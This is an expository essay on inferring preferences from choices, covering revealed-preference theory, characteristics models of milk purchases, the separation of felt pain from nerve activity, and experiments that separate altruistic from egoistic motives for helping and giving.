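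The *cautious* predictor makes a prediction for a new context only if that context offers exactly the same bundles of listed properties as one the observer has already seen. Its predictions are correct as long as some explanation in terms of the listed properties holds for all of the person's choices, seen and unseen, even if the observer hasn't found that explanation.

The *semi-courageous* predictor requires only that the new options match those of an earlier context in the properties the person cares about, and that the new context has the same context properties as one already seen. Its predictions are correct if the explanation the observer has adopted also holds in the new contexts.

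With the *courageous* predictor, he can also ignore changes in the surroundings that have never affected what she cares about. If the clinic starts to play music and her concerns have been the same on every visit, he predicts as if there were no music. He must also assume that he has already found every feature of a context that can change her concerns. Dietrich and List warn that someone who has never watched a person choose among luxury goods can't know whether the presence of those goods would change what that person cares about.

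Suppose our patient has bought the ordinary anaesthetic at £30 and refused a £30 sugar pill, which did nothing for her pain or her nerves. The clinic now offers the £30 drug that stops only the pain. The cautious predictor makes no prediction, because no earlier option combined nerve activity, no pain and a £30 fee. The semi-courageous predictor makes one of two predictions, depending on which account the observer has adopted.

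| What she minds | How going without looks to her | How the new drug looks to her | Earlier menu that looked the same | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt pain | painful, free | painless, £30 | no treatment or the anaesthetic at £30 | buys the drug |
| Nerve activity | nerves active, free | nerves active, £30 | no treatment or the sugar pill at £30 | goes without |

Both predictions follow from accounts that fit everything she has done. Dietrich and List's guarantee applies to whichever account still holds on the new menu, so it can't help the observer choose between them beforehand. He can avoid the mistake by staying with the cautious predictor, but then he makes no prediction about any menu that could separate the two properties.

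### What shoppers pay for each characteristic

Economists have long used a similar idea to find out what people would pay for each feature of a product. Terence Gorman applied it to eggs in a paper written in 1956 and published in 1980, and Kelvin Lancaster based a general theory of the consumer on it in 1966. In these *characteristics models*, people want goods for their characteristics, such as the fat in milk. Characteristics usually come in amounts, whereas properties in Dietrich and List's theory are either present or absent.

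Blow, Browning and Crawford (2005), in *Revealed preference analysis of characteristics models*, a discussion paper that later appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies*, worked out what purchases reveal on this view. Suppose that a good contains an amount a₁ of one characteristic, a₂ of another, and so on. Let π₁, π₂ and so on be what a little more of each characteristic is worth to the shopper in money. If she buys the good, then

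price = a₁π₁ + a₂π₂ + …

A consumer would buy more of a good if its characteristics were worth more to her than its price, and less if they were worth less. The price of each good she buys therefore equals the total value she places on its characteristics, which gives an economist one equation per good. He can solve for the value of each characteristic if the goods differ enough in what they contain. If she doesn't buy a good, its price is at least as high as the total value she places on its characteristics.

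Blow and her co-authors applied this to the milk purchases of 2,500 Danish households in 1999 and 2000. The households chose among six kinds of milk, full-fat, semi-skimmed and skimmed, each either organic or conventional. The model has three characteristics: fat, organic production and "milkiness", which stands for whatever all milk has in common. Take a household that buys three of the six kinds at their average prices in the data, in kroner per litre, with fat measured in centilitres:

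- conventional full-fat: 6.11 = milkiness + 3.5 × fat
- conventional skimmed: 5.09 = milkiness + 0.1 × fat
- organic skimmed: 6.30 = milkiness + 0.1 × fat + organic

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 1.02 kroner for 3.4 centilitres of fat, or 0.30 kroner per centilitre. Milkiness is then worth 5.06 kroner a litre and organic production 1.21. These figures are close to the medians Blow and colleagues recovered from the actual purchases: 0.32, 5.07 and 1.20.

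A household that buys only organic full-fat milk at 7.34 kroner gives us one equation for three unknowns, so we can't tell from its purchases whether it is paying for the fat or for the organic farming. Blow and her colleagues could find unique values for 1,385 of their households, but they caution that these are not representative of the population, because they exclude households that only ever bought one type of milk.

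Even if the household bought all six kinds of milk every week, an economist could not separate the values of two characteristics that always come in the same proportion. Suppose that every milk contained one unit of vitamin A for each centilitre of fat. The equations would then contain only the sum of the values of fat and vitamin A, and the 0.30 kroner would be that sum. The usual model excludes such perfect collinearity by assuming that the table of characteristics has full column rank. The patient's case violates this assumption because felt pain and nerve activity are two columns with identical entries.

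Some properties of milk coincide in this way in the Danish study. The model treats water, calcium and certain vitamins as common to all six milks and combines them into one property, "milkiness". The household in our example pays about 5 kroner a litre for milkiness, but we cannot tell from its purchases how much of that is for the calcium.

The study also tested whether the three characteristics could explain what each household bought. For 94% of households, some utility function over the six kinds of milk fitted their purchases, and for 76%, some utility function over the three characteristics did. These tests placed no limit on the prices of milks that a household did not buy. When those prices were filled in from other households' purchases, the figures fell to 71% and 60%. If a household buys every good and passes the first test but fails the second, some set of additional, unobserved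 characteristics will always make its purchases fit, and usually more than one set will. An economist can therefore infer from a failure of the second test that the list of characteristics is too short or otherwise wrong, but not what to add.

A price can also mislead an economist about a characteristic he has listed correctly. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (2026) deals with habit-forming characteristics such as sugar, nicotine and caffeine. What someone pays for coffee today may reflect both how much she enjoys caffeine now and how today's cup will affect her later enjoyment. An economist who attributes the whole price to present enjoyment conflates these two things, which coincide in every cup.

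### Ranges of values and shares of people

Recent work makes fewer assumptions but gives less precise answers. Economists usually analyse choices between whole products with statistical models that assume a particular distribution for the unexplained part of people's tastes. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, instead looks for every set of values that could explain a person's choices. In the simplest version of his method, each characteristic has a fixed value per unit, and each choice implies an inequality: the chosen option was worth at least as much to the person, net of its price, as each option she rejected.

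He applied a more flexible version to a survey about repairing streams, forests and bird populations damaged by acid rain in the southern Appalachians. He estimated that the average household would pay between $44 and $210 for a given set of improvements. A conventional model had put the figure at $49. The wide range shows how much of that figure's precision came from the conventional model's stronger assumptions.

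For our patient, the simple version gives the same range for felt pain as before, from nothing to £100, however many prices she faces. Banzhaf proves that the range for each characteristic narrows to a single value as choices accumulate, but only if the characteristics on offer vary continuously enough to provide every comparison needed. Choices can't provide a comparison between two properties that always occur together.

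Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, ask when an analyst who sees only the market share of each option can work out the proportion of each type of person in a population. The analyst needs to know which options each type might choose, but not how often it chooses them. If every type can be paired with a different option that it might choose, the market shares identify the proportions, except possibly in rare cases where the choice probabilities happen to cancel out. If no such pairing exists, the shares never identify them. One of their extended examples applies the result to Lancaster's bundles of characteristics.

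A clinic that sells only the £40 anaesthetic cannot meet this condition if some of its patients care only about avoiding the feeling, the others care only about avoiding the nerve activity, and each would pay up to £100 to do so. All of them buy the anaesthetic, so their choices don't distinguish the two groups. Kops and colleagues give a similar example, in which two types always choose the same thing.

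If the clinic adds the £30 drug that stops only the pain, patients who mind the feeling switch to it, and those who mind the nerve activity stay with the anaesthetic. The clinic can then work out the proportions from one day's sales, without following individual patients from visit to visit. If 70 of 100 customers buy the drug, 70% of them mind the feeling.

This calculation works only if there are just two types of patient. A patient who minds each property at £50 would lose £40 by buying the anaesthetic and £80 by buying the drug, including £50 for the nerve activity it leaves. She would buy the anaesthetic, and the clinic would count her among those who mind only the nerve activity. The clinic would need a different choice from each of the three types, but nobody in this example goes without treatment, so patients choose only the anaesthetic or the drug. The clinic could separate her from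 the others by raising the price of the anaesthetic to £90 and keeping the drug at £30. She would then switch to the drug, losing £80, while patients who mind only the nerve activity would still buy the anaesthetic.

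## Do felt pain and nerve activity come apart, and what do people choose when they do?

The £30 drug that removes the pain and leaves the nerves firing is hypothetical, but morphine comes close to it. How close depends on which nerve activity we mean. A burn activates *nociceptors*, nerve cells that respond to heat, pressure or chemicals strong enough to damage tissue. Their fibres run to the spinal cord, where they release chemical transmitters that excite a second set of cells. Those cells pass the signal up to the brain, where some activity accompanies the feeling of pain. Someone who says that a patient avoids "nerve activity" could mean any of these stages, and felt pain is much easier to separate from activity at the first stage than from activity at the last.

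The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) draws a similar distinction in its definition of pain, as Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*. Pain is "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling such an experience. *Nociception* is the activity that a harmful stimulus produces in the nervous system. A note to the definition states that pain and nociception are different phenomena and that pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons. A 2019 draft made the stronger claim that pain cannot be *reduced* to activity in sensory pathways. The final wording concerns only what counts as evidence of pain, so it is compatible with the view that pain is identical with some activity in the brain.

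### Pain without the signal, and the signal without pain

*What Is Pain?*, a lecture on the history of the subject, mentions that some people who have lost a limb still feel pain in it. The nociceptors in a missing foot can't be firing, but the cut nerves higher up the leg may be, so phantom pain doesn't clearly separate the feeling from all peripheral activity. Strokes provide a better case. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a 2025 review, reports that strokes in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, frequently cause lasting pain. Because the damage is in the brain, a patient whose arm hurts for this reason may have nothing wrong with the arm. If she seeks relief, she isn't trying to reduce nociceptor activity there.

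The reverse case, a signal without pain, is harder to establish. Henry Beecher, an American army doctor in the Second World War, found that many badly wounded soldiers did not complain of serious pain. *Pain Sensitivity*, a history of the topic, quotes his remark that a man with no wound pain would still protest "as vigorously as a normal individual" at a clumsily inserted needle. Beecher suspected that the emotions of combat, or relief at leaving the front for a hospital, had suppressed the pain. His observations show injury without pain, but he had no recordings from the soldiers' nerves, so we can only guess how much of the signal got through.

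Placebo relief raises the same difficulty. A patient may hurt less after taking an inert pill that she believes in, but her belief may have weakened the pain signal as well as the feeling. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) describes systems that run down from the brain and adjust the processing of pain signals on their way up.

The most detailed recordings come from research on congenital insensitivity to pain, a group of rare genetic disorders. Some people with these disorders lack a working version of Nav1.7, a channel that lets sodium into nerve cells and helps them fire. In *A central mechanism of analgesia in mice and humans*, MacDonald, Sikandar and colleagues (2021) tested the common assumption among researchers that these people feel no pain because their nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli, are silent. They deleted the channel from the sensory neurons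 of mice. The mice tolerated more heat before pulling away, yet heat and ice water set off about as many nerve impulses as in normal mice.

The signal failed at the next stage. In slices of spinal cord, the experimenters needed about three times the usual current to make the sensory fibres release their transmitter. Naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, brought the current needed back to normal. Injecting naloxone into the spines of living mice reversed 76% of the insensitivity to heat, while a version that cannot enter the brain or spinal cord had no effect. The animals' own opioids were apparently blocking the signal in the spinal cord. Naloxone also made two of the three people tested more sensitive to pain.

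If the same mechanism operates in people, some of them have active nociceptors but feel no pain. The evidence conflicts. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* (Mckenzie, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites human studies that found a loss of working pain fibres, and a mouse study in which the impulses failed to start and opioids played no part. When the mice lose the gene may explain some of the disagreement. *Sodium channels Nav1.7, Nav1.8 and pain*, a 2024 review, attributes the opioid mechanism to mice that lack the gene from the embryonic stage, and a loss of firing to mice that lose it as adults. In another form of the disorder, caused by mutations in the gene NTRK1, most pain fibres fail to develop or survive. These patients lack both the nerve signal and the feeling of pain, so their cases don't separate the two.

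People with these disorders injure themselves often. Mckenzie and colleagues describe one centre where 35 patients with the NTRK1 form underwent 358 procedures between 1990 and 2013. But someone who cannot feel a burn may not know that she has one. Gerrans quotes a report of a woman who often smelled her burning flesh before she noticed any injury. She could hardly have chosen to avoid an injury she hadn't noticed, so frequent injuries don't show that people mind injury only when it hurts.

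One man in the study by MacDonald and colleagues learned as an adolescent to detect a tingling when something dangerously hot or sharp touched him. Above 42°C, the tingling grew stronger with the heat, but he never found it unpleasant. He uses it to avoid injury, so tissue damage can motivate someone who feels no pain. For most people, damage is a third property that usually accompanies pain and nerve activity. Damage can't explain why our patient pays £40 at the clinic, because the anaesthetic doesn't undo her burn.

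### Drugs that act at different stages

A local anaesthetic stops the signal in the peripheral nerves. Suzetrigine, which the United States approved in 2025 for acute pain, does so to a lesser degree by blocking Nav1.8, a sodium channel that nociceptors need in order to fire repeatedly. Opioids such as morphine act mainly in the spinal cord, where they reduce the release of transmitter from nociceptors' endings, and in the brain. Gerrans reports that low doses of morphine already have their full effect on brain regions associated with the unpleasantness of pain.

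| | Local anaesthetic | Suzetrigine | Opioid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing of peripheral nerves | stops | falls | changes little |
| Signal in the spinal cord | stops | falls | falls |
| Brain activity that accompanies pain | falls | falls | falls |
| Felt pain | stops | falls | falls |

Suzetrigine reduces both peripheral nerve activity and felt pain, so a patient's choice to buy it doesn't show which of the two she wants to reduce. Morphine relieves felt pain but leaves much of the peripheral firing in place, so someone who minded only the firing would have little reason to take it. People in pain ask for morphine, which is strong evidence against the idea that they are trying to avoid peripheral firing.

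The inference has two weak points. People may want morphine because it can make them calm or euphoric. They may also not know where it acts, and a patient who wrongly thinks that it quiets the nerves in her hand could want it for that reason. Neither explanation seems likely for most people in severe pain, but an observer who saw only the purchases could not rule them out.

A direct test would offer patients a choice between a drug that removes only the feeling and one that removes only the signal. The drugs would have to match in price, side effects and risk of addiction, and the patients would have to know what each one does. MacDonald and colleagues recorded nerve impulses, reflexes and pain ratings, and Mckenzie and colleagues review cases involving genes, injuries and anaesthesia. Neither paper reports choices between such drugs. A trial of suzetrigine against an opioid wouldn't provide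 them either, because both drugs are meant to relieve the feeling, and a patient might prefer suzetrigine only because she fears addiction.

### Feeling pain without minding it

In 1928, the physicians Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp objects from dull ones but hardly reacted when they pricked, struck or pinched her. Patients with this condition, which became known as *pain asymbolia*, say they feel pain but it doesn't bother them. The philosophy paper *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* (2012) mentions that such a patient may laugh when someone sticks a pin in his hand, or turn the hand over so that the other side can be pricked too. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about thirty.

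Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, examined six patients with damage to one side of the brain. In all six, the damage included the insula, a region folded beneath the outer surface. They suggested that the damage had cut the connection between areas that register the sensation and areas that produce the emotional response. If this is right, what we have been calling "the feeling" has two parts, a sensation and its unpleasantness, which occur together in nearly everyone. (The IASP makes unpleasantness part of the definition of pain, so by its standard these patients are not in pain at all. That affects only what we call their condition.)

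An asymbolic patient would presumably not pay £40 for an anaesthetic. This doesn't show that the rest of us pay only to escape the unpleasantness and would not mind the sensation alone, because the brain damage may have changed what the patient cares about. Suppose a stroke made her asymbolic, and she now turns down the anaesthetic she used to buy. She may have always minded only the unpleasantness, which has gone, or she may have minded the sensation for its own sake until the stroke removed that concern. To tell these apart, the observer would need to have offered her, before the stroke, a drug that took away the unpleasantness and left the sensation.

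Many philosophers would say that these are not separate things to mind. On what *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* calls the *desire view*, a pain is a neutral sensation that is unpleasant because the person wants it to stop. A choice could still distinguish the hypotheses. A pill that removed this desire but not the sensation would not give her what she wants now, so she would pay for it only if she also wanted to be rid of the desire.

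The paper rejects the desire view, at least if a desire is only a disposition to act. It uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he believes is off. The disposition explains why he turns on radios but not why doing so would seem worthwhile to him. The unpleasantness of the pain in a scalded foot does give you a reason to lift the foot out of the bath, so the unpleasantness must involve more than a disposition to make the sensation stop. The paper instead defends the view that an unpleasant pain is an experience of something bad happening in the body. This view is closer to ordinary experience, since someone with a scalded foot usually attends to the foot and not to her desires.

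Asymbolia may also involve more than losing the unpleasantness of pain. The six patients did not react to threatening gestures, and five also ignored verbal threats, so they seem to have stopped worrying about their bodies in general. Gerrans discusses the philosopher Colin Klein's proposal that asymbolic patients are detached from their pain, as if it belonged to somebody else. If so, a patient might turn down an anaesthetic because the pain doesn't seem to be hers, rather than because it isn't unpleasant.

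The clinical evidence is thin too. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) point out that Berthier and colleagues tested their asymbolia patients soon after their strokes, that the damage often extended beyond the insula, and that no later study had replicated the result. They also tested a man they call Roger, who had lost 90% of his insula and nearly all of two other regions that researchers associate with the suffering caused by pain. They asked him to keep his hand in water at 0°C for as long as he could. He lasted 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 for 29 healthy men. He gave the pain the highest possible rating on three of the four trials, so losing these regions did not stop him from suffering.

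Gerrans reports that patients who had lobotomies for chronic pain said the pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them, and that their automatic reactions to painful stimuli were intact or even exaggerated. *Pain behavior without pain sensation* (Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues, 2020) describes four people whose epileptic seizures made them behave as if in pain, although they reported feeling none. So flinching is a poor guide to whether someone feels pain or minds it. Patients on morphine sometimes say their pain has stopped bothering them, but *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* cites evidence that they still want it to end and have lost only their anxiety about it. Such a patient might still pay for a drug that also removed the sensation.

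### More pain, remembered as less

An experiment with cold water separated the amount of pain people felt from the amount they remembered. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to put one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. On another trial, each student did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the experimenter warmed the water by about one degree. The trials were planned to differ only in the extra 30 seconds of milder pain, and their order varied from student to student.

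When the students then chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. In a second version, where nobody had to rate the pain as it happened, 24 of 37 did the same. If they had all been choosing the trial with less total pain, they would all have chosen the shorter one.

Kahneman and colleagues explain the result by how people judge a past episode. They propose that a person roughly averages the worst moment and the last one and largely ignores how long the episode went on. On the students' scale from 0 to 14, the average discomfort at 60 seconds was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one, and by the end of the long trial it had fallen by 2.65. If we take the reading at 60 seconds as the worst moment, then

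remembered discomfort of the short trial = (8.4 + 8.4) / 2 = 8.4

remembered discomfort of the long trial = (8.3 + 5.7) / 2 = 7.0.

The individual choices fit this explanation. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who noticed little or no improvement, six chose the short trial and five chose the long one.

Memories of a medical procedure follow the same pattern. In a study by Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman, which the cold-water paper summarises, patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They judged the whole procedure immediately afterwards and again a month later. Their ratings of the worst and final moments predicted these judgments well, but the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, made no significant difference. The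 doctors and nurses, who had not seen the ratings, judged the patients' discomfort in the same way. Because the patients were judging a procedure they had already had, the study is direct evidence about memory but not about choice.

### Did the students want more pain?

Kahneman and colleagues think the students made a mistake. Most of them wrongly remembered the longer trial as causing less discomfort overall, and their choices closely followed that memory. A student who wants as little pain as possible but misremembers which trial had less will choose the one with more. His choice is then evidence of a false belief, and he still wants as little pain as possible.

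Other readings fit the choices equally well. He might care about the memory itself and accept some extra pain for a better one. Or he might prefer unpleasant experiences to end gently. Stephanie Beardman argued that the results do not require us to call such preferences irrational. *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* (2000) supports her conclusion and speculates that there are biological reasons for giving extra weight to the worst and last moments.

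A different choice could distinguish between some of these interpretations. After 60 seconds, the experimenter could offer the student either a dry towel or another 30 seconds in slowly warming water.

| What he wants to avoid | Trial he repeats | Choice at 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain, which he remembers correctly | short | towel |
| Total pain, which he misremembers | long | towel |
| A bad memory | long | more water |
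| An abrupt ending | long | more water |

Kahneman and colleagues doubted that the students who chose the long trial would turn down the towel. Most people would probably agree, but the experiment did not include this offer. Their other evidence is that nobody mentioned an advantage of the long trial that made the extra pain worthwhile. One student muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

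The paper ends with a medical example. A doctor could add a few minutes of milder pain to a procedure so that the patient remembers it more favourably. Few patients would agree if the doctor described the plan beforehand, yet the cold-water results suggest that most patients who had been through both versions would choose to repeat the longer one. An economist who infers preferences from choices would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same patient, depending on whether the patient chose from a description or from memory.

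In *Enduring Pain for Money*, Read and Loewenstein (1999) told 82 students and staff at the University of Illinois in advance how long the pain would last. They offered each person $1, $3 or $5 for keeping a hand in ice water for one, three, five, seven or nine minutes. Participants accepted or refused each of the 15 offers, knowing that one offer, drawn at random, would count. They accepted fewer offers as the time got longer and more as the payment rose. Read and Loewenstein conclude that people neglect duration when they look back on pain, but care about it a good deal when they choose between future pains of a stated length. This supports the view that the students in the earlier experiment misjudged the two trials and did not want more pain.

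People who had held a hand in the ice water for 30 seconds accepted 4.2 of the 15 offers on average, while those who had only heard about it accepted 9.9, even though both groups rated the pain almost the same. Some participants had focused on a nut and bolt during the 30 seconds because they believed the experiment was about manual dexterity. In this group, people who answered immediately accepted 2.6 offers, and those who answered a week later accepted 5.6. People who had concentrated on the cold gave similar answers at either time.

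Every group considered the same water and the same payments. Nothing suggests that the water would have hurt one group less than another or set off less nerve activity, so the groups differed in how painful they expected it to be. The £100 that our patient would pay likewise depends on how much pain she expects when she chooses. If her memory of the burn fades, she may offer less next time even though she minds pain just as much. Her memory can therefore affect her choice even if she doesn't care about the memory itself. It may simply be her best evidence of how much the treatment will hurt.

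### After the nociceptors

Suppose the clinic gets a drug that removes our patient's pain but leaves her nociceptors firing at full strength, and she will pay up to £100 for it. If the values of removing the pain and stopping the firing are additive, she does not mind the firing. But the drug also removes the unpleasantness of the sensation, the bad memory she would have taken home, and the brain activity that accompanies pain. She could be paying for any of these, or for some combination.

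The observer would need a separate offer for each. To test whether she minds the sensation itself, he could offer a drug that removed its unpleasantness but left the sensation, and a low dose of morphine may come close. To test whether she minds the memory, he could offer a drug that let her feel everything and remember nothing, as some sedatives roughly do. She would pay nothing for this second drug if she cares only about how the treatment feels, and up to £100 if she cares only about how she will remember it.

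To separate the feeling of pain from the brain activity that accompanies it, he would need a drug that removed the feeling without changing the activity. No clinic has such a drug, and researchers do not yet know which activity it would have to preserve. Roger suffered in the cold water even though he lacked most of the brain regions that had seemed essential to suffering, so preserving activity in those regions would not be enough.

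## How have experiments separated motives that usually occur together?

Psychologists who study helping and economists who study charitable giving face the same difficulty as the observer at the clinic. Relieving another person's suffering usually also relieves the helper's own distress at watching it. Giving to a charity increases what it receives and usually makes the donor feel good too. An experimenter can separate these motives by changing what happens to a person who declines to help, or how much a charity receives from others.

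### Four situations instead of two

An experimenter tries to add the two situations that the observer at the clinic never saw, one with only the first property and one with only the second, and compares choices there with choices when both or neither are present. If changing the first property changes people's choices, whether or not the second is present, and changing the second does not, their choices respond to the first. The experimenter can also check whether the effect of changing both properties equals the sum of their separate effects.

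Each participant usually faces only one of the situations, because having just refused to help a victim would affect how somebody responds to a second request. The experimenter assigns people to situations at random, so the groups differ only by chance apart from the situation they face. The result is the share of each group that made a given choice, so it doesn't measure what any one participant cares about.

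### Watching Elaine

The psychologist Daniel Batson argued that people sometimes help others for the others' sake. His hypothesis is about *empathic concern*, an emotion such as sympathy that one person feels for another in need (National Humanities Center, *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, 2009). In *Evidence for Altruism* (1991), Batson and Shaw call a motive altruistic if its ultimate goal is to benefit the other person and egoistic if its ultimate goal is to benefit oneself. Egoistic helpers want to end the other person's suffering only as a means of benefiting themselves.

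In 1981, Batson and four colleagues had 44 female students watch another student, Elaine, on what they took to be live television. Elaine was due to receive ten rounds of electric shocks and visibly suffered in the first two. The experimenter then asked the watcher whether she would take Elaine's place. (Elaine was an actress on a videotape, and nobody received any shocks.)

Half the watchers knew they had to watch only the first two rounds, so they could refuse and leave. The other half expected to watch all ten. The experimenters also varied how much the watchers felt for Elaine by giving them a questionnaire in which her values and interests were either similar to their own or different.

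Let *e* be what it is worth to a watcher that Elaine is spared the remaining shocks, *d* what it is worth to be spared the sight of them, and *c* the cost of taking them herself. If these add up, then

difficult escape: she helps if e + d > c

easy escape: she helps if e > c.

When escape is easy, she will see no more shocks whether she helps or refuses, so *d* has no effect on her choice, just as the freezing waiting room had no effect on choices among treatments. Easy escape should therefore reduce helping among people who help in order to stop watching, but not among people who help for Elaine's sake.

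A second experiment, with 48 women, varied their emotions in another way. Each took an inert capsule, supposedly for a different study. The experimenters told some that it would make them feel warm and sensitive, and others that it would make them uneasy. A woman who thought the capsule had caused her warm feelings would conclude that Elaine had mainly upset her, while one who thought it had caused her uneasiness would conclude that she mainly sympathized with Elaine.

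| Group | Helped when escape was easy | Helped when escape was difficult |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: Elaine unlike the watcher | 18% | 64% |
| First experiment: Elaine like the watcher | 91% | 82% |
| Second experiment: watcher feels mainly distress | 33% | 75% |
| Second experiment: watcher feels mainly empathy | 83% | 58% |

Women who felt little for Elaine, or were mainly upset by her, helped less than half as often when they could easily leave as when leaving was difficult. The others helped at least as often when leaving was easy. Of the eleven women who resembled Elaine and could easily leave, ten offered to take her shocks.

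Each group had only 11 or 12 women. If resemblance made no difference when escape was easy, a gap as wide as two helpers against ten would occur in about two of every thousand experiments. The drop from seven helpers to two among women who did not resemble Elaine is weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in twelve. But In-Mind's *Altruism*, an overview of this research, reports that more than half a dozen experiments have used the same logic, and that people with little empathic concern consistently help less when escape is easy. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes a 1983 version in which, among people who expected to watch every round, the distressed were more likely to help than the empathic. Distress can evidently be a strong reason to help when helping is the only way to end it.

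However, a woman who feels for Elaine may expect to keep thinking about her all evening, so refusing to help and leaving the room might not spare her the distress. In 2009, Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker tested this by leading some participants to expect that they would soon forget about a person in need, and others to expect that they would remember. Those who felt strong empathy were about equally willing to help whichever they expected.

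### Sadness and oneness

The psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed a different egoistic motive, which EBSCO's *Altruism, cooperation, and empathy* calls negative state relief. Watching someone suffer makes people sad. Leaving would not cheer them up, but helping might, so giving people an easy escape does not show whether they help for the victim's sake or to improve their own mood.

Cialdini and his colleagues tried to separate the wish to help someone from the wish to feel better in a 1987 experiment. They told some participants that a drug they had taken would keep their mood fixed for the next half hour, so helping would still benefit the other person but wouldn't make the helper feel better. Participants whom the experimenters had encouraged to empathise helped less if they believed their mood was fixed. This supports Cialdini's explanation that people who empathise help in order to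 improve their own mood, although the news about the drug may also have distracted participants from the person in need.

If people help in order to feel better, they should help less when something else is about to cheer them up. Mark Schaller and Cialdini reported in 1988 that empathic participants did help less, but Batson's group reported in 1989 that they did not.

A 1990 experiment by John Dovidio and two colleagues is harder to reconcile with the mood explanation. They led participants to empathise with a young woman about one of her two problems, then gave each participant a chance to help with just one problem, either the same one or the other. Empathy increased helping only with the problem that had prompted it. If the participants had just wanted to cheer themselves up, helping with the other problem should have worked equally well.

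Cialdini, Brown and colleagues later turned to another rival explanation in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship When One Into One Equals Oneness* (1997). They suggested that people locate part of themselves in those they are close to. Someone who helps her sister would then partly be helping herself, and her empathy would merely accompany this sense of *oneness*. Participants imagined a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative in need and said how much they would help. Once the researchers controlled statistically for oneness, empathic concern no longer predicted how much participants said they would help.

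But Cialdini's group measured empathy and oneness instead of varying them separately, so oneness may have seemed to explain the helping only because they measured it more accurately. Batson's group responded in the same year with experiments that separately varied empathy and whether the person in need belonged to the participant's own group. Empathy increased helping whether or not the person belonged to that group. In 2002, however, Jon Maner and several co-authors, including Cialdini, again found that empathic concern stopped predicting help once they controlled for oneness and negative feelings.

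In 2018, William McAuliffe and three colleagues published a larger online experiment whose results favoured Batson's explanation. They had committed to an analysis plan beforehand. Empathic concern predicted how well participants supported a distressed stranger, and oneness and self-centred emotions did not explain this. They also found a problem with the standard way of varying empathy, which is to ask some people to imagine the victim's feelings and others to stay objective. Asking people to stay objective clearly reduced empathic concern, but asking them to imagine the victim's feelings did not clearly raise it above the level of people given no instructions. Earlier experiments may therefore have mostly shown what happens when people hold back their sympathy.

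These experiments make it hard to believe that empathic people help only to stop watching someone suffer. The evidence on whether they help to relieve their own sadness is mixed, but Dovidio's result is strong evidence against that being the whole explanation. The case for oneness depends mainly on regressions, and the experiments that varied closeness directly do not support it.

### Giving, and feeling good about it

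Economists often assumed that donors are *pure altruists*, who care about their own spending and the total a charity receives, but not about who provides it. As long as other people's donations stay the same, each dollar a donor gives adds exactly one dollar to the total, so researchers cannot tell from her gifts whether she cares about the total or about giving.

The economist James Andreoni allowed for both. In Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, donors may also want a *warm glow*, a private benefit that they get only from their own gifts. In the two models,

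utility of a pure altruist = u(own spending, charity's total)

utility of an impure altruist = u(own spending, charity's total, own gift).

Suppose a donor has $46 and a foundation has given $4 to a cause. She gives $21, so the cause receives $25 and she keeps $25. Now suppose the government first takes $6 from her and gives it to the cause, so that before she gives anything, she has $40 and the cause has $10. If she is a pure altruist, she will cut her gift by $6, to $15, because that restores the outcome she chose before. Economists call this complete *crowding out*. If she also enjoys giving, she will enjoy a $15 gift less than a $21 one, so she will give a little more than $15, and crowding out will be incomplete.

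Andreoni had another reason to doubt pure altruism. Under it, the share of people who contribute should shrink towards zero in a large economy, because others already give so much that almost nobody would have a reason to add to it. Andreoni points out that this is hard to reconcile with how many people donate to organisations such as the American Red Cross.

### A gift that adds nothing

Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An experimental test of warm glow giving*, designed an experiment in which students' donations did not increase what the charity received. Each of 144 students at Saint Cloud State University chose one of ten charities, to which the experimenters promised $10. Each student also received $10 and could pass on any part of it, but the experimenters would cut their own donation by the same amount. (In the last session, both sums were $15.) The charity would get the same total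 whatever the student did, so a pure altruist would give nothing.

Of the 102 students who correctly answered a later question about the rules, 57% gave something, and the average gift was about 20% of the money. In comparable experiments where gifts did increase what charities received, the average gift had ranged from 30% to 49%.

Crumpler and Grossman excluded students who misunderstood the rules, because such students could err only by giving. From the third session onwards, they also had students take a short quiz before deciding. Among students who understood the rules, 77% gave in the first two sessions and 51% in the later ones. The quiz may not fully explain the drop, since only students in the first two sessions could choose to have their names listed as donors.

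The design has a weakness that better quizzes would not fix, because every dollar a student gave also saved the experimenters a dollar. Crumpler and Grossman acknowledge that some students may have given out of kindness to the experimenters, or because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. So the experiment separated giving from a gain to the charity by tying it to a gain to the experimenters.

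Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Michael Johnston varied how they described the money students could give. They started some students with $18 and their chosen charity with $2, and others with $15 and $5. When they told students that a tax on an original $20 had paid for the charity's share, the extra $3 for the charity reduced students' own gifts by the full $3. When they didn't mention a tax, it didn't reduce gifts at all. A pure altruist would have treated the two descriptions alike. Someone who wants a warm glow might not, because learning of the tax may make her feel that she has already given.

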